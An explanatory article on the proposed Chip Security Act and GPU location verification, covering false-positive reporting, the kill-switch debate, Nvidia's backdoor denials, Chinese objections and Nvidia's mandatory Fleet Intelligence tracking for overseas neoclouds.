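Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy group at Georgetown University, estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to distinguish an approved data center from a warehouse in the same city. The bill is mainly meant to detect whether a chip has reached a prohibited country,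 which usually doesn't require a street address.

Even a perfect location check would not detect remote use of chips, which is one of Congress's concerns. In his opening statement at a December 3 hearing, published in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass the check because they are where the exporter said they would be. Someone with a stolen signing key, like those extracted in TEE.fail, could also fool a location check.

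### When a failed check becomes an accusation

Huizenga's text lets Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, even if there is no evidence that the chip is in China. A server that gets no answer from the chip can't confirm that, so a broken network card could trigger a report.

An example with invented numbers shows who might end up in those reports. Suppose exporters have sent 1,000,000 chips abroad and smugglers have taken 2,400 of them to China. Suppose too that, over a year, the checks catch every smuggled chip but wrongly fail 0.5% of the rest.

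- Smuggled chips that fail: 2,400
- Honest owners' chips that fail: 997,600 × 0.005 = 4,988
- Share of failed chips that belong to honest owners: 4,988 ÷ 7,388 ≈ 68%

About two-thirds of the chips that failed the check would belong to honest owners, even though the check is right 99.5% of the time. If failing the check disabled a chip, those owners would have 4,988 idle chips. If it only produced a report, the chips would keep working, but Commerce would have 4,988 mistaken reports.

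| Why the check fails | If the chip only reports | If the chip locks |
|---|---|---|
| The network is slow | The owner has to explain the delay or get a faster reply | The chip stops until a reply is fast enough |
| The chip is away for repair | The owner needs records of where it went | The repairer may be unable to test it |
| A faulty update affects thousands of chips | Commerce gets thousands of similar reports at once | Thousands of chips stop at once |
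| A smuggler has moved the chip to China | Officials can investigate, but the smuggler can keep using it | The smuggler has to defeat the lock |

Reporting is much better for honest owners than a lock when the fault is widespread. After a bad update, a company could keep serving customers while it and Commerce found the cause, whereas a lock would turn the same mistake into something like the CrowdStrike outage. With a lock, the owner would also lose the chip's rental value while waiting for a decision on an appeal.

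A single unexplained failure may be worse for the owner, because a locked chip makes the problem obvious, while an owner may not know that someone has reported a chip that still works. Officials could remember the suspicion when the company next applies to buy chips, and a supplier might delay an order or refuse repairs to protect itself. These effects would partly match those of a lock, but the owner would have no locked chip to recover.

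The penalties could also encourage companies to report too much. Under Huizenga's text, breaking the new rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The maximum civil fine under that law is about $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For 2,400 chips at a hypothetical $30,000 each, the maximum would be $144 million. The bill contains no penalty for an honest report that turns out to be wrong, so an exporter unsure about a failed check would have a strong reason to report it.

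### What an honest owner gets

The main protection in Huizenga's text is that Commerce's reporting rule should allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism. Commerce would decide how long that is. A few days might be enough for a congested link, but an owner waiting for a replacement part could need weeks. A longer period would also give smugglers more time to use or hide the chips.

The bill does not require anyone to tell an owner about a report, explain why the check failed, or correct the record when the owner turns out to be innocent. It also creates no appeal process. California's phone law requires a lock to be reversible, but the bill has no equivalent requirement for undoing a false accusation.

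Existing law fills only part of this gap. Commerce generally must give notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing a civil fine. But the bill adopts the 2018 law's procedural rules, which exempt most export-control decisions from the ordinary federal law that lets people ask courts to review agency actions. An owner facing a fine therefore has more protection than one whose orders keep getting delayed.

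The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. An honest owner could use an accurate record to show that a chip was where it should be. The record would probably also help second-hand buyers if someone updated it after each sale, but an outdated entry could make a lawful buyer look like a smuggler.

Commerce could fix much of this in its final rules, with no change to the bill. It could require companies to notify the owner, repeat a failed check before reporting it, and remove a report once a later check clears the chip. The bill requires Commerce to consult the public and to propose who must comply and how they should share information, so owners will have a chance to ask for these protections.

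### Whether the bill rules out a kill switch

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip work only in permitted places. Supporters of the bill can point to a clause in Huizenga's text under which nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or meaningfully weaken its cybersecurity. Another provision applies the same wording to location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

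The clause means that the bill does not require Commerce to demand kill switches, but it does not clearly forbid Commerce from doing so. The same list preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. When Commerce later studies stronger mechanisms, it has to examine ways to prevent tampering and any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, which could include locks.

Commerce would find it politically difficult to introduce kill switches under a law whose supporters had said it did not require them. Still, "Commerce may not require" them would be a stronger assurance than "nothing directs Commerce to require" them. Congress could add that prohibition in one line if it wants to limit the law to reporting.

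The study of stronger mechanisms has to cover their effect on performance, the new vulnerabilities they might introduce, and the cost of defeating them at scale. It does not specifically have to estimate how many honest owners' chips would fail, even though a failure rate that is tolerable for reporting could be unacceptable for a lock.

Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness. It would first have to conclude that the mechanisms were inconsistent with national security interests and that its other export powers had not dealt with competing foreign chips. The waiver protects American chip companies more than individual owners.

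### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

Chinese officials responded to the bill's original version within months. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed to meet US export limits on China, and to supply supporting documents. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American AI experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The US government had restricted the H20 in April and said in July that it would allow sales again.

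Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control and would give hackers and hostile governments a target. He compared this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

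Some supporters of kill switches had compared them to features that let people find or erase a lost phone. Reber replied that those are optional software features controlled by the user, not hardware backdoors. The distinction is fair, although Apple can also remove an Activation Lock.

Reber's security argument is strong against a command that one company or government can send to every chip, especially after the extortion over Nvidia's mining limit. It is much weaker against a timed location check, because a chip can answer a message without giving anyone a way to read its owner's data or stop the chip.

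Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers. A false rumor of a backdoor can reduce sales almost as much as a real backdoor, because customers can't easily inspect a modern chip. Publishing the design of a location check would help, but might not satisfy a government that distrusts any American control over its chips. In July 2026, Beijing condemned the plan to add the Chip Security Act and the two other measures to the defense bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

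American chip companies objected on more practical grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Lawmakers had argued since 2025 that the necessary technology already existed.

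In November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view. He said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Foster's account is one lawmaker's recollection of private talks, but Nvidia's own products offer some support for it.

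### Tracking software becomes compulsory

In December 2025, NVIDIA described new software for monitoring data center GPUs as "opt-in". The software, Fleet Intelligence, shows customers how their chips are performing and can also indicate where the chips are. It became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they have to use the software to show where their GPUs are, and that a new compliance chief will report to both Nvidia's chief executive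 and its board. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had given no start date.

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and response delays to judge whether chips are in authorized places. This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but it does not show how well they work against a determined smuggler, because customers who volunteered for monitoring had little reason to cheat. The trade group's stronger objection was therefore that the checks were "untested."

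The requirement also weakens Nvidia's contrast with phones, since the software is no longer optional for a neocloud that has to run it. Software that only reports is still not a kill switch. But Nvidia would be both the neocloud's supplier and the first company to judge a suspicious result, so a mistaken report could put the neocloud's next order at risk. Commerce could reduce that risk by letting the neocloud appeal the result to someone other than Nvidia.

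Three days after the announcement, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed export rules. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants every exported chip tagged so officials can tell which country it goes to.

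According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect. An honest owner whose chip failed the check could lose the use of it while trying to prove its location.
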